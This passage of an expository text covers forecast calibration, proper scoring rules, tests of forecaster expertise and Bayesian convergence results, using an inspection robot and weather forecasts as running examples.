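The first sum is the *calibration error*, which is 0 for calibrated forecasts. The second is the *resolution*, which is larger when the forecasts better separate cases with high frequencies from cases with low ones. Higher resolution lowers the score, and lower scores are better. The final term is the variability of the outcomes, which is the same for every forecaster.

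Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition* derives Murphy's formula in a way that makes its terms easier to understand. It replaces each original forecast with the frequency that followed it, fₖ. The calibration error is how much this replacement improves the score. The resolution is how much the corrected forecasts beat a constant forecast of f, and the variability is the score of that constant forecast. The score of the original forecasts is therefore the calibration error, minus the resolution, plus the variability.

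The table adds two robots that can tell cool days from hot ones but give the wrong probabilities. All the figures are for a long record in which the frequencies match the chances.

| Forecasts (cool, hot) | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Average cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.1600 | 10 |
| 0.02, 0.38 | 0 | 0.0324 | 0.1276 | 6 |
| 0.12, 0.48 | 0.0100 | 0.0324 | 0.1376 | 10 |
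| 0.04, 0.60 | 0.0244 | 0.0324 | 0.1520 | 6 |

The robot that forecasts 0.12 or 0.48 is miscalibrated, but it has a better Brier score than the calibrated robot that always forecasts 0.2. It is also easier to fix. The record shows that only 2% of the runs with a forecast of 0.12 failed, so the engineer can have the robot replace 0.12 with 0.02. This kind of correction won't help the constant robot, which needs a thermometer to tell which runs are more likely to fail.

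Murphy's formula can mislead if the robot rarely repeats a forecast. If every forecast is different, each forms a group of one, in which the event's observed frequency is either 0 or 1. Replacing the forecasts with those frequencies would give a perfect score of 0 but would be useless for new cases. Analysts usually sort such forecasts into bins, such as all those from 0.1 to 0.2. Siegert notes that Murphy's three terms may then fail to add up to the score of the original forecasts.

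Resolution also depends on the forecast used for comparison. Siegert analysed forecasts of average European summer temperatures for 1983 to 2009, using a score for continuous quantities that is measured in degrees. Compared with always forecasting the overall distribution of temperatures, their resolution was 0.079 degrees. Temperatures rose over the period, so a simple forecast based on the previous summer did better than the overall distribution. Compared with that simple forecast, the resolution was only 0.043 degrees.

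*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split to proper scores in general and shows that being better informed, in a precise sense, improves the resolution term. So the lead of the robot with the thermometer is not specific to the Brier score. Its average logarithmic score is 0.38, compared with 0.50 for the constant robot.

### Seidenfeld's objection

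An engineer who wants to avoid debates about chance might choose calibration as a standard. Seidenfeld (1985), in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*, objects that scoring forecasters by their calibration over a short record is improper because it encourages them to hedge. A forecaster can score better by announcing the more predictable frequency of a large class of cases than by using all its evidence about the case at hand.

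If the forecast equals the chance p on each of n independent days, the squared gap between the forecast and the observed share averages p(1 − p)/n. Over a record of 10 days, half of them hot, the informed robot's expected calibration error is (0.0196 + 0.2356)/10, or about 0.026. If the robot ignores the thermometer and says 0.2 every day, all 10 days fall into one group, and the expected error drops to 0.1276/10, or about 0.013. A robot that we reward only for calibration can therefore halve its expected penalty by hiding what it knows.

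The robot can also repair a bad record with dishonest forecasts. Suppose it has forecast 0.2 on 100 days and seen 25 failures. If it also forecasts 0.2 on the next 25 cool days, the probability that none of them will bring a failure is about 0.6. In that case, the record will show 25 failures in 125 days, exactly one in five. If the robot also acts on these forecasts, it will stop for 25 needless inspections, at an average extra cost of 8 each.

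Over a long record, the calibration errors of honest and hedged forecasts both shrink towards 0, so the robot gains less by hedging. But calibration then no longer gives it a reason to use its thermometer. The Brier score does, because a constant forecast raises the robot's expected penalty by the lost resolution, 0.0324. Seidenfeld's objection is therefore an argument against using calibration as the only standard. An engineer can still check calibration to find errors that she can correct.

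### Scores as average losses

In the table, the robot that forecasts 0.12 and 0.48 has a better Brier score than the one that forecasts 0.04 and 0.60, but it costs 4 more per day. Its forecast of 0.12 misses the chance by less than the other robot's 0.60 does on hot days, but 0.12 is above the threshold of 0.1, so the robot stops when it should carry on. We can explain why a proper score can rank the two robots in the wrong order by looking at what it measures in practical terms.

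*A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish 1989) introduces a way to compare forecasters that includes all proper scoring rules and all simple two-decision problems as special cases. Levinstein uses a theorem of Schervish's to connect scoring rules with decision problems, starting with a choice between two actions. One action is better if the event happens and the other is better if it does not, so the agent switches between them at some threshold credence q.

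In the inspection example, a robot that carries on and has a failure loses 100, when stopping would have lost it only 10, so its avoidable loss is 90. If it stops when nothing would have failed, its avoidable loss is 10. The two avoidable losses add up to 100, which Levinstein calls the *stakes*. Dividing each by the stakes gives 0.9 and 0.1, which are 1 − q and q for the threshold q = 0.1. Every two-action problem of this kind reduces to a threshold and stakes.

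Now suppose that the agent does not yet know which problem it will face. Let m(q) be the weight of problems with threshold q, which combines how likely they are with how high their stakes will be. If the event happens, an agent with credence r will have made the wrong choice in every problem with a threshold above r. If the event doesn't happen, it will have made the wrong choice in every problem with a threshold below r. Its expected avoidable losses in the two cases are

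∫ᵣ¹ (1 − q) m(q) dq and ∫₀ʳ q m(q) dq.

By Schervish's theorem, these two formulas always define a proper scoring rule, which is strictly proper if m is positive almost everywhere. Apart from some uninteresting exceptions, every proper rule has this form. If m(q) is always 2, the integrals are (1 − r)² and r², which give the Brier score. If m(q) is 1/(q(1 − q)), they are −ln r and −ln(1 − r), which give the logarithmic score. This second m is largest near 0 and 1, so the logarithmic score suits an agent whose important decisions have thresholds there.

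In the robot example, the Brier score corresponds to assuming that the inspection price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A robot's average avoidable loss is then 50 times its Brier score. That loss is 6.88 for the robot that gives probabilities of 0.12 and 0.48, and 7.6 for the one that gives 0.04 and 0.60. So the Brier score ranks the robots correctly if the engineer has no idea what an inspection will cost. If she knows that the price will always be 10, all the weight is at q = 0.1, and she can compare what the robots would pay at that price.

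Levinstein concludes that the right score depends on the decisions an agent expects to face. He would not use the logarithmic score unmodified even for rare disasters. The difference between a 0.01 and a 0.0001 credence that his house will burn down affects how much insurance he should buy, but he would do nothing differently if his credence were one in ten million instead of one in a million. It is hard to explain from the idea of accuracy alone why absolute error is a bad measure. His approach can explain it, because no set of two-action problems generates absolute error as a score. The derivation assumes that neither the agent's credence nor its action affects whether the event happens.

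### Calibration for a particular decision

If we know the decision, we can also ask for less than full calibration. In 2021, Shengjia Zhao and colleagues proposed *decision calibration*, which requires forecasts to be right only in the ways that matter to a given set of decision-makers. The inspection robot uses its forecast only to decide whether to stop. It can therefore predict its total costs if its forecasts add up to the actual number of failures on the days when it carries on, and likewise on the days when it stops. (Multicalibration, by contrast, takes no account of what anyone will do with the forecasts.)

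Suppose a robot recognizes cool days but forecasts a failure probability of 0 on half of them and 0.04 on the other half, at random. On hot days it always forecasts 0.38. Over 500 cool days it predicts 10 failures in total, which is the average number when the chance is 0.02. At the original inspection price, it therefore predicts its costs correctly and makes the same choices as the informed robot. But it is not calibrated, since 2% of the days with a forecast of 0 end in failure. If the price of inspection falls to 3, the threshold becomes 0.03, and the robot will pay for an inspection on half the cool days to avoid an average loss of only 2. On the other half it will carry on without inspecting and predict no failures, when it should expect about 5.

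Höltgen's theorem about predicted and actual totals makes the same point for decisions in general. He illustrates it with rain forecasts in steps of 0.1. Carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 1, and getting wet without one is a loss of 3, so someone who trusts the forecast should take an umbrella when it is above 0.25. She can predict the total loss from this policy if the forecasts above 0.25 add up to the number of rainy days among those days, and the forecasts below 0.25 do the same for theirs. If the forecasts are calibrated at every value, she can predict the total loss for any threshold. Since the threshold of 0.25 has the lowest predicted loss, it will also have the lowest actual loss on that set of days. This follows by arithmetic, whether or not rain has an objective chance.

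The argument requires the costs to be the same every day, or her forecasts to be calibrated within each set of days with the same costs. It also requires her to compare only a limited range of policies. Over d days there are 2ᵈ ways to choose when to take an umbrella, and correctly predicting the cost of every one would require forecasts of 0 on every dry day and 1 on every wet one. Calibration also doesn't show whether better information would lower her costs. The robot that always says 0.2 correctly predicts that its costs will be 10 a day, but it can't learn from its calibration that a thermometer would reduce them by 4. Höltgen acknowledges that calibration cannot be the only standard, since a constant forecast of the average frequency satisfies it.

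The biggest assumption is that the forecasts will be calibrated on future days. Höltgen supports this with a result that counts samples from a finite population, as his theorem with Williamson about training sets does. Suppose a method's forecasts are 0.2 too high on average over the whole population. The average error would be smaller than 0.05 in at most about 10% of the possible samples of 200 cases and 0.4% of those of 500. A good record on a large sample is therefore unlikely to be misleading if nothing has biased the choice of cases. The engineer still has to argue that her past runs are a fair sample of a population that includes the future ones.

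Höltgen is more cautious about rare and serious decisions, such as choosing a breast cancer treatment. A patient faces too few of these to assume that the forecasts will be calibrated on them, so he suggests that being risk-averse may be more sensible than maximizing expected utility. Interval forecasts are one way to model this. They count as calibrated if the number of events falls between the sum of their lower limits and the sum of their upper limits. If the robot forecasts a probability between 0.01 and 0.05 for each of 500 runs and is calibrated in this weaker sense, it will have between 5 and 25 failures and lose between 500 and 2,500 by carrying on every time. It would lose 5,000 by stopping every time, so it can choose without a more exact forecast. A forecast of "between 0 and 1" is always calibrated in this sense, but it would put the loss from carrying on anywhere from 0 to 50,000,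 which is too wide a range to help the robot choose.

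## Calibration on every sequence, with or without knowledge

Höltgen's argument lets an engineer predict her costs if the robot's forecasts stay calibrated, but she still has to show that they will. She could skip that step if she had a forecasting method that was calibrated whatever happened. Here, calibration means long-run calibration.

### A fixed rule always fails somewhere

If the method is deterministic, the history determines the next forecast, so an adversary who knows the method can calculate each forecast in advance. The adversary makes it rain on every day with a forecast below 1/2 and keeps every other day dry. At least one of these two groups contains infinitely many days, and in that group the average forecast differs from the frequency of rain by at least 1/2.

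An adversary can make Laplace's rule miscalibrated just by alternating wet and dry days. The rule forecasts rain with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k wet days out of n.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 3/7 |
| Weather | dry | wet | dry | wet | dry | wet |

A forecast of exactly 1/2 is always followed by a dry day, and a lower forecast by a wet day. The wet-day forecasts approach 1/2 from below, so the forecasts look calibrated if we group all those near 1/2 together. Some deterministic methods can guarantee a smoothed kind of calibration that treats 0.499 and 0.5 as nearly the same forecast, so the adversary can make them fail only tests that separate the two sharply.

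Mark Schervish showed that every forecasting method fails on uncountably many sequences. Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, strengthens this result with a game in which two players take turns adding a finite run of days to the weather record. The first player wants the forecaster to be calibrated and the second does not. On each of her turns, the second player makes it rain when the forecast is below 1/2, and continues until the average error on either the low-forecast days or the high-forecast days exceeds 1/4. She can do this however long the first player's turns are, so the error never settles at 0. Topologists call a set of sequences negligible if the second player can always keep the record out of it. The set of sequences on which a given method is calibrated is negligible in this sense.

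### Oakes's theorem

The adversary argument also answers the question of whether a coherent forecaster can be calibrated on every possible sequence. Suppose that a coherent robot has forecast a failure probability of 0.2 on many runs and that 40% of them failed. It can't start saying 0.4 whenever its distribution Π gives 0.2, because Π already fixes a forecast for every history, including this one. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a coherent forecaster is nevertheless certain that it will be calibrated. He saw that calibration and coherence could never conflict if Π were calibrated on every possible sequence, a property he called *self-calibrating*. He thought the existence of such a distribution doubtful but not impossible.

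In 1985, Oakes, in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, settled the matter in a single page. Given any Π, let the true probability of rain be f(x) on each day when Π's forecast is x, where

f(x) = x + 1/2 if 0 ≤ x ≤ 1/2, and f(x) = 1 − x if 1/2 < x ≤ 1.

Under P, the true probability of rain is f(x) when the forecast is x, and f(x) never equals x. For example, f(0.2) = 0.7 and f(0.9) = 0.1. On the days when the forecast is a, the weather behaves like independent tosses of a coin with chance f(a) of rain, so the share of wet days approaches f(a) instead of a. Π is therefore not calibrated under P. Since Π was arbitrary, no Π is self-calibrating.

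The argument works only if some forecast recurs infinitely often. If a forecaster gave 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001 and so on, the true probabilities would be 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, and the gap between them would shrink to zero. This doesn't make self-calibrating priors possible, because the original adversary would keep every day dry, and that forecaster would be miscalibrated too.

Oakes builds P from Π, so each P is designed to make one particular forecaster fail. His theorem does not show that coherent forecasters are miscalibrated in general, and a machine whose Π equals P will be calibrated with true probability 1. Dawid's comment on Oakes is titled "The impossibility of inductive inference" in his list of *Publications*. Belot credits the comment, together with Oakes's paper, with the result that no forecasting system is calibrated on every sequence, even when the test only separates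 high forecasts from low ones. Taken literally, the title overstates this result, because inductive inference does not have to work on every sequence, only on those that the world produces.

### Foster and Vohra's answer

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* treats forecasting as a game against Nature. Nature wins if the forecaster may not randomize, but with randomization there is a method whose calibration error approaches 0 on any sequence, with probability approaching 1. According to Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022), several journals rejected the paper because they thought the result could not be true, and it was published in 1998, seven years after the technical report.

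Suppose the forecaster draws 0.45 or 0.55 each day with equal probability. The adversary wants rain after 0.45 and a dry day after 0.55, but it has to choose the weather before it sees the draw. If it makes half the days wet, about half the days with each forecast will be wet, so both forecasts will be off by only about 0.05. If it makes every day wet, the forecaster has to notice and raise its forecasts. The hard part is finding a method that responds well to everything the adversary might do.

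Hart proves that one exists in a few steps.

1. Choose a number of days T and allow only N forecasts, the midpoints of N equal intervals. For N = 10 they are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The forecaster's penalty is the average distance between its forecasts and the frequencies that follow them, Σ (n_d/T)|f_d − d|, where the forecaster says d on n_d days and a share f_d of those days are wet.
2. Imagine first that the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy, including any probabilities it uses. Each day the forecaster can work out the probability of rain and announce the nearest allowed forecast, which is at most 1/(2N) away.
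3. Luck adds a further error. Over n_d days, the number of wet days typically differs from its expected value by at most ½√n_d. Adding this up over the N forecasts and dividing by T gives at most ½√(N/T), which is 1/(2N) if T = N³. The expected penalty is then at most 1/N.
4. So for every strategy of the adversary, there is a reply that keeps the expected penalty to 1/N. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, there must be a single randomized strategy that does so against all of them.

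The last step is surprising because having a good reply to each strategy does not usually mean having one reply that is good against all of them. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match. If she knows how likely her opponent is to choose heads, she can win at least half the time by choosing his more likely side. If she doesn't know, she can still win half the time by tossing a fair coin, though no fixed choice guarantees this. Von Neumann proved that in any zero-sum game where each player has finitely many strategies and may randomize, a player can guarantee the same expected payoff without knowing her opponent's probabilities as she can when she knows them.

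With N = 10, the forecaster needs 1,000 days to guarantee an expected error of at most 0.1. This guarantee is too weak for the inspection decision, where the threshold is also 0.1. To guarantee an error of 0.01, the bound requires a million days, or more than 2,700 years of daily runs. Some methods may do better than the bound, but the possible improvement is limited. Hart cites a proof that the guaranteed error cannot shrink faster than about T^−0.472, while N³ days for an error of 1/N corresponds to T^−0.333.

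The minimax proof shows only that a method exists. Researchers have since constructed explicit methods. Some need very little randomness, because they calculate a forecast and then randomly round it up or down to a nearby value.

### What the adversary may not see

The adversary can know the method, all the past weather and forecasts, and the probability of each forecast today. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes the usual model, in which only the forecaster's random draw is hidden from the adversary. If the adversary sees today's draw before choosing the weather, it can again make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 1/2, and Belot notes that randomizing then makes no difference. Rain doesn't depend on the forecast, but some outcomes do depend on announced probabilities, as when a warning makes people take care.

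The probability in Foster and Vohra's guarantee comes from the forecaster's own random draws, so it is neither P nor Π. The guarantee holds for every sequence, so nobody needs to assume that the weather has chances. Randomizing every day is equivalent to drawing one complete deterministic method, and so one Π, before the first day. The guarantee is compatible with Oakes's theorem because, although each Π fails on some sequences, most of the draws do well on any given sequence.

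However, the announced numbers are poor candidates for credences. A robot that announces 0.45 today would have announced 0.55 on another random draw, without any change in its credence about rain, because it chooses the numbers to keep its record calibrated.

### Passing without knowledge

The method uses no meteorology, so a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can expect to pass a long enough calibration test. Passing therefore doesn't prove that the forecaster knows the chances.

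An engineer could make the test harder by checking calibration on selected days. Suppose the weather repeats dry, dry, wet, wet forever and the robot always says 0.5. It is calibrated overall, on odd days and on even days. But every day that follows two dry days is wet, so checking only those days shows that the robot is miscalibrated on them. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) describes a result of Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra that limits this approach. For any list of such checks, even an infinite one that includes every rule a computer could apply, some randomized method passes them all on every sequence.

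Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating*, conclude that anyone testing for expertise should use the Brier score, because a forecaster can always make its calibration error small, while resolution is harder to fake. They also show that a forecaster need not sacrifice expertise for calibration. A simple deterministic procedure can take any forecaster's announcements as they arrive and, in the long run, achieve a Brier score lower than the forecaster's own by the forecaster's calibration error. For the robot that said 0.12 on cool days and 0.48 on hot ones, this would bring the score down to about that of the robot that knew the chances.

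How strongly a good calibration record suggests knowledge also depends on how the robot was developed. The results above concern forecasters designed to pass the calibration test. If an engineer built a robot without considering the test, the robot might well have failed if it were ignorant, so passing is some evidence of knowledge. Passing is weaker evidence if she tried a thousand designs and kept the best-calibrated one.

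### Testing experts

Perhaps a better test than calibration would catch ignorant forecasters. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, start with an even simpler test, which compares the average forecast with the overall share of wet days. An ignorant forecaster can pass it by forecasting 1 if its forecasts so far have been too low on average, 0 if they have been too high, and 1/2 if they have been exactly right. After the first day, this means forecasting with certainty that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's. The total of the forecasts always differs from the number of wet days by exactly 1/2, so after 200 days the average forecast differs from the share of wet days by 0.0025, whatever the weather.

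Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that better tests of this general kind have the same weakness. Consider any test that is based on the daily forecasts and outcomes and produces a result after a fixed number of days. Suppose a forecaster who announces the true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever P is. Then some randomized strategy that uses no knowledge of P passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence.

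A one-day test shows why. If ε is 0.05, the test may fail a forecaster only if an outcome occurs that the forecaster gave a probability of 0.05 or less. An ignorant forecaster can therefore always pass by saying 1/2. For longer tests, the proof again uses a minimax theorem. Nature picks a distribution for the data, possibly at random. A random choice among distributions is itself a distribution, and a forecaster who knew that distribution could pass by announcing its daily probabilities. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to each of Nature's choices, and the theorem turns these replies into a single strategy that works against all of them. Keeping the test secret doesn't help if the forecaster knows how likely each possible test is, because a random choice among such tests is also a test of this kind.

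Olszewski and Sandroni removed the fixed deadline by considering tests that can fail a forecaster at any time, as long as the decision uses only the data and the forecasting rule up to that point. An ignorant forecaster can pass any such test with a probability arbitrarily close to the one the test guarantees to an informed forecaster. Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, extended the result to day-by-day tests whose result can depend on the entire infinite record. His only condition is that the test be a Borel function, which covers any test built up from finite checks in the usual ways. If we accept the axiom of choice, there are non-Borel tests that nobody can manipulate, but they can't be run in practice.

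### Tests that catch the ignorant

The tests that avoid these theorems all change the set-up. One such test compares two forecasters, one of which announces the true probabilities, by checking which gave the observed data the higher probability. Let p be the probability that the informed forecaster gave to the whole record and q the probability that its rival gave. The average of q/p under the true distribution is at most 1, so the chance that q is at least 20 times p is at most 5%, however the rival makes its forecasts. But p can quickly become much larger than q. In the earlier example of hot and cool days, the robot with a thermometer gives a typical 100-day record about 150,000 times the probability that the constant forecast of 0.2 gives it. By Jeffreys's law, a rival whose q stays close to p must make forecasts close to the true probabilities on most days.

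Foster and Vohra describe a test by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein that compares forecasters and reaches any desired reliability in a fixed time. Another, by Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart, checks whether each forecaster is calibrated on the days selected by the others' forecasts. But these comparisons need an informed forecaster. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that if neither forecaster knows the truth, both can independently make false forecasts that pass a test designed to identify the informed one.

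Another option is to restrict the possible P. Recall the machine whose devices print "heads" with a chance of either 0.8 or 0.2. Suppose the tester knows that P is one of these two and requires the forecaster to name one. After 100 trials, the test fails anyone who named 0.8 if fewer than half the results are heads, and anyone who named 0.2 if more than half are. An informed forecaster almost always passes, while an ignorant one can only guess and fails about half the time.

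This works because the forecaster is not allowed to hedge. Suppose the test must also pass the true forecasts when Nature picks the device at random. Those forecasts start at 0.5 and move as the results come in, and the test must accept them with probability at least 1 − ε. Since each device comes up half the time, someone who uses these forecasts fails with probability at most 2ε on either device, without knowing which one it is. The tester therefore has to rule out mixtures or find another restriction that stops an ignorant forecaster from passing this way. In one test that Foster and Vohra describe, P must be learnable from data and must eventually leave a forecaster little to learn, and the forecaster must name a date by which it will have learned enough to predict long-run frequencies sharply. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) shows that a test can also work if P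 is exchangeable, but its guarantee is topological, like Belot's, and doesn't give a probability of catching an ignorant forecaster.

In a related approach, *Mostly Calibrated* (Feinberg and Lambert, 2011) constructs a calibration test that ignorant forecasters cannot manipulate. An informed forecaster can fail it, but only if the true distribution P belongs to a topologically small set.

The tester can also ask for more than daily forecasts. In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) assume that the forecaster hands over its whole distribution at the start, including what it would forecast after histories that never happen. Tests of this kind assign each distribution a small set of sequences that has probability 1 under that distribution, and fail the forecaster if the data fall outside the set. Providing the whole distribution is awkward for a human expert but easy for a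 machine, since an engineer with a copy of the program can run it on any history. However, according to Foster and Vohra, even a version that always fails an ignorant forecaster after finitely many days may take an extremely long time, and how long depends on the forecaster.

Finally, the ignorant strategies may take more computing power than any forecaster has. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) gives a fast test that uses this limit. The test treats the sequence of 0s and 1s as a number followed by a list of proposed factors, for instance 8,051 followed by 83 and 97. If the factors are correct, the test fails any forecaster that didn't give them a high probability. A forecaster that knows P runs little risk of failing, because correct factors that P makes improbable will rarely turn up. An ignorant forecaster has to give a high probability to any correct list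 that might appear, so it must be able to factor the numbers itself. Nobody knows a fast way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer. Fortnow and Vohra's 2006 version gets a similar result from a class of problems that computer scientists believe are even harder.

Foster and Vohra conclude from this that we should be suspicious when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test. But an inspection robot's records don't contain factoring problems. Ordinary calibration tests also offer no such protection, because simple methods can pass them.

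## Convergence: when a machine's probabilities approach the true ones

A forecaster can pass ordinary calibration tests without its forecasts ever approaching the true probabilities. An engineer would prefer a robot whose forecasts do approach them as its record grows. The idea that more data should bring two forecasters closer together goes back at least to de Finetti in 1937, according to Vovk's *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (2007). David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the first general theorem about it in 1962.

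### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

The theorem applies when Π gives positive credence to every event that has positive probability under P (that is, when P is *absolutely continuous* with respect to Π). After each history hₜ, let dₜ be the largest gap between P(E | hₜ) and Π(E | hₜ) across all future events E, such as rain tomorrow or the weather over the next century. If the theorem's condition holds, dₜ approaches 0 with P-probability 1.

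The condition is hard to meet because it also covers events that no finite number of observations can settle. Suppose a coin has a 0.4 chance of heads on each toss. Under P, the share of heads converges to exactly 0.4 with probability 1. A machine that uses Laplace's rule gives this event a credence of 0 and never changes it. Its forecasts for the next toss still approach 0.4, so short-term forecasts can become accurate even when the condition fails. But *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the condition is essentially necessary for merging about the whole future.

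Blackwell and Dubins were Bayesians, and *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that on a Bayesian reading of their theorem, P is one person's opinion, and the theorem describes only what that person expects to happen to someone else's forecasts. It has consequences for the world only if P is the true distribution. The paper also gives a version that doesn't assume either forecaster is right. This version, which is related to Jeffreys's law, describes an explicit betting strategy that discredits at least one of two forecasters unless their forecasts merge.

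### A true hypothesis with positive credence

An engineer can't check the condition event by event, but she can meet it by giving the machine a list of hypotheses that includes the true one. Each hypothesis ν is a distribution over whole sequences, and the machine starts with a positive credence in each. Π is then the average of the hypotheses, weighted by these credences. If P is on the list with credence w, then for every event E

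Π(E) ≥ w P(E),

because P's own contribution to the average is w P(E) and the other contributions can't be negative. So Π cannot give a credence of 0 to anything that has positive probability under P. Researchers say that such a machine's initial credences contain a *grain of truth*.

The same inequality limits how wrong the forecasts can be. It implies that no record can be more than 1/w times as probable under P as under Π, so the logarithm of that ratio is at most ln(1/w). Averaged under P, this logarithm is a sum of daily terms called *relative entropies*. If the true probability of rain is p and the machine forecasts q, the day's relative entropy is

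p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is never less than 2(p − q)². Therefore

the total expected squared error, Σₜ E[(pₜ − qₜ)²], is at most ½ ln(1/w),

even if the machine goes on forecasting forever. With a credence of 0.01 in the true hypothesis, the limit is about 2.3. An error above 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total, so the machine will make at most 230 errors of that size on average. Halving the initial credence raises this figure by only about 35.

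Ray Solomonoff obtained a bound of this kind for a learner that considers every distribution a program can generate. According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, he published the theory in 1964 and the first error estimate 14 years later. The learner favours simple hypotheses, giving a distribution whose shortest program is K bits long an initial credence of roughly 2⁻ᴷ. If that distribution is the true one, the total expected squared error is at most about 0.35K, or about 350 for a 1,000-bit program.

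The bound does not determine when the errors will come. Suppose a robot has a credence of 0.99 that its joint will never fail, and 0.01 that it will work for 10,000 days and then fail every day. If the joint first fails on day 10,001, the robot's forecast probability of failure for that day is 0.01. The squared error is 0.98, well within the limit of 2.3, but no one could have predicted it from the 10,000 days of perfect forecasts before it.

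Good forecasts also lead to good decisions. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a bound for a machine that always chooses the act with the lowest expected loss. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, the machine's total expected loss L and the loss L* of a machine that knows P satisfy

√L ≤ √L* + √(2 ln(1/w)).

Suppose the inspection robot loses 1 for a failure and 0.1 for an inspection, and the chance of a failure is always 0.2. A robot that knows that chance will always stop to inspect, so it loses 100 over 1,000 runs. With w = 0.01, the learning robot loses at most 170. In the original units, its extra loss is at most 7 per run. Over 100,000 runs, this maximum falls to about 0.6 per run. These figures assume that the robot finds out whether the joint would have failed even when it stops.

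### Lists that are too long to use

The engineer cannot fully follow Solomonoff in putting every possible hypothesis on the list, because Putnam's argument rules out any computable machine that uses Solomonoff's credences exactly. Those credences also depend on the length of programs, which varies with the programming language. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a sufficiently poor choice of language makes the error bound arbitrarily large.

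Approximating Solomonoff's learner does not preserve its guarantee either. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) study machines whose logarithmic score is slightly worse than the exact mixture Π's, by an average of η bits over sequences drawn from Π. They prove that in an environment to which Π assigns initial credence w, such a machine's extra squared error can be as large as a constant times η/w.

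Li and Teng start with an opening run of data that has a small probability under Π but is certain to occur in one environment. Their machine copies Π except after this opening, where it forecasts 1/2 for a while regardless of what it has seen. If the opening has a probability of 0.001, 100 such forecasts worsen the average score by at most 0.1 bits. But in that one environment the machine makes all 100, even though the data there are perfectly predictable. When Li and Teng average over environments, weighting each by its initial credence, the extra error is only proportional to η. They suggest that this contrast helps explain why AI systems can do well on benchmarks overall but badly in rare settings.

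An engineer who knows more about the problem can choose a smaller class. If she is sure the data are independent tosses of a coin, she can use Laplace's rule. The true bias then has credence 0, so the bound above does not apply. The total error still grows only with the logarithm of the number of tosses. For a 0.4 chance of heads, the total expected squared error is about 2.9 over the first million tosses, and it rises by about 0.55 each time the number of tosses increases tenfold.

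### When the true distribution is missing

A machine is *misspecified* if its hypothesis class leaves out the true distribution. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 0.4, but a machine has only two hypotheses, that the chance is 0.2 and that it is 0.6, and gives each a credence of 1/2.

The machine's first forecast is the average of 0.2 and 0.6, which is 0.4, the true chance of heads. Its forecasts then get worse as it updates on the tosses. Each head triples the odds in favour of 0.6, and each tail halves them. After 1,000 tosses with 400 heads, the odds are about 17 billion to 1 in favour of 0.6, so the machine is almost certain that the chance of heads is 0.6 and forecasts heads with that probability. It will pay 50 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if the coin lands heads, and lose 10 cents on average.

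In general, the machine's credence concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest relative entropy from the truth. Here the relative entropy is about 0.105 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) per toss for 0.2 and 0.081 for 0.6, so the odds in favour of 0.6 grow by a factor of about e^0.024 per toss on average.

This growth is slow compared with the random variation in the tosses, so the machine may become certain of the other hypothesis along the way. If only 370 of the first 1,000 tosses land heads, the odds are about 10¹³ to 1 in favour of 0.2. The chance that the machine will favour 0.2 is about 20% after 1,000 tosses and less than 1% after 10,000. The machine's confidence at any one time shows only that one hypothesis fits the tosses so far much better than the other.

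Relative entropy can also favour a forecast that is worse by other measures. If we replace 0.2 with 0.21, which is closer to the true 0.4 than 0.6 is, the machine still settles on 0.6, because 0.21 has a relative entropy of 0.093 and 0.6 has one of 0.081. Misspecification does little harm, however, if the class contains something close to the truth. With 0.41 on its list, the machine would become certain of 0.41, which is off by only 0.01.

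Sometimes the frequency of an outcome has no limit for a machine's probabilities to approach. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) describes a sequence of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, with each run twice as long as the last. Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of about 2/3 at the end of each long run of heads, just before an even longer run of tails. Its forecasts swing between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever.

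Gelb argues that real machines will always be misspecified, because a machine is part of the world it has to predict and cannot contain a complete model of something more complex than itself. Vanessa Kosoy, whose research programme Gelb's post introduces, criticises Bayesian agents for a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

A reader of the post objected that a machine can sometimes recognize a hypothesis without being able to compute its predictions. For example, suppose an unknown rule assigns a number to every network. One hypothesis is that the number is the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other, and another is that it is the size of the largest group with no connections between its points. Both numbers are hard to compute for large networks, but a machine that can ask about a fully connected network of n points will get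 n if the first hypothesis is true and 1 if the second is, so one answer is enough to identify the true hypothesis. According to the reply under the post, the example is valid but such cases are rare outside contrived problems. This seems right for the physical world, where no one can write down the true hypothesis.

### Bounding the probability of harm

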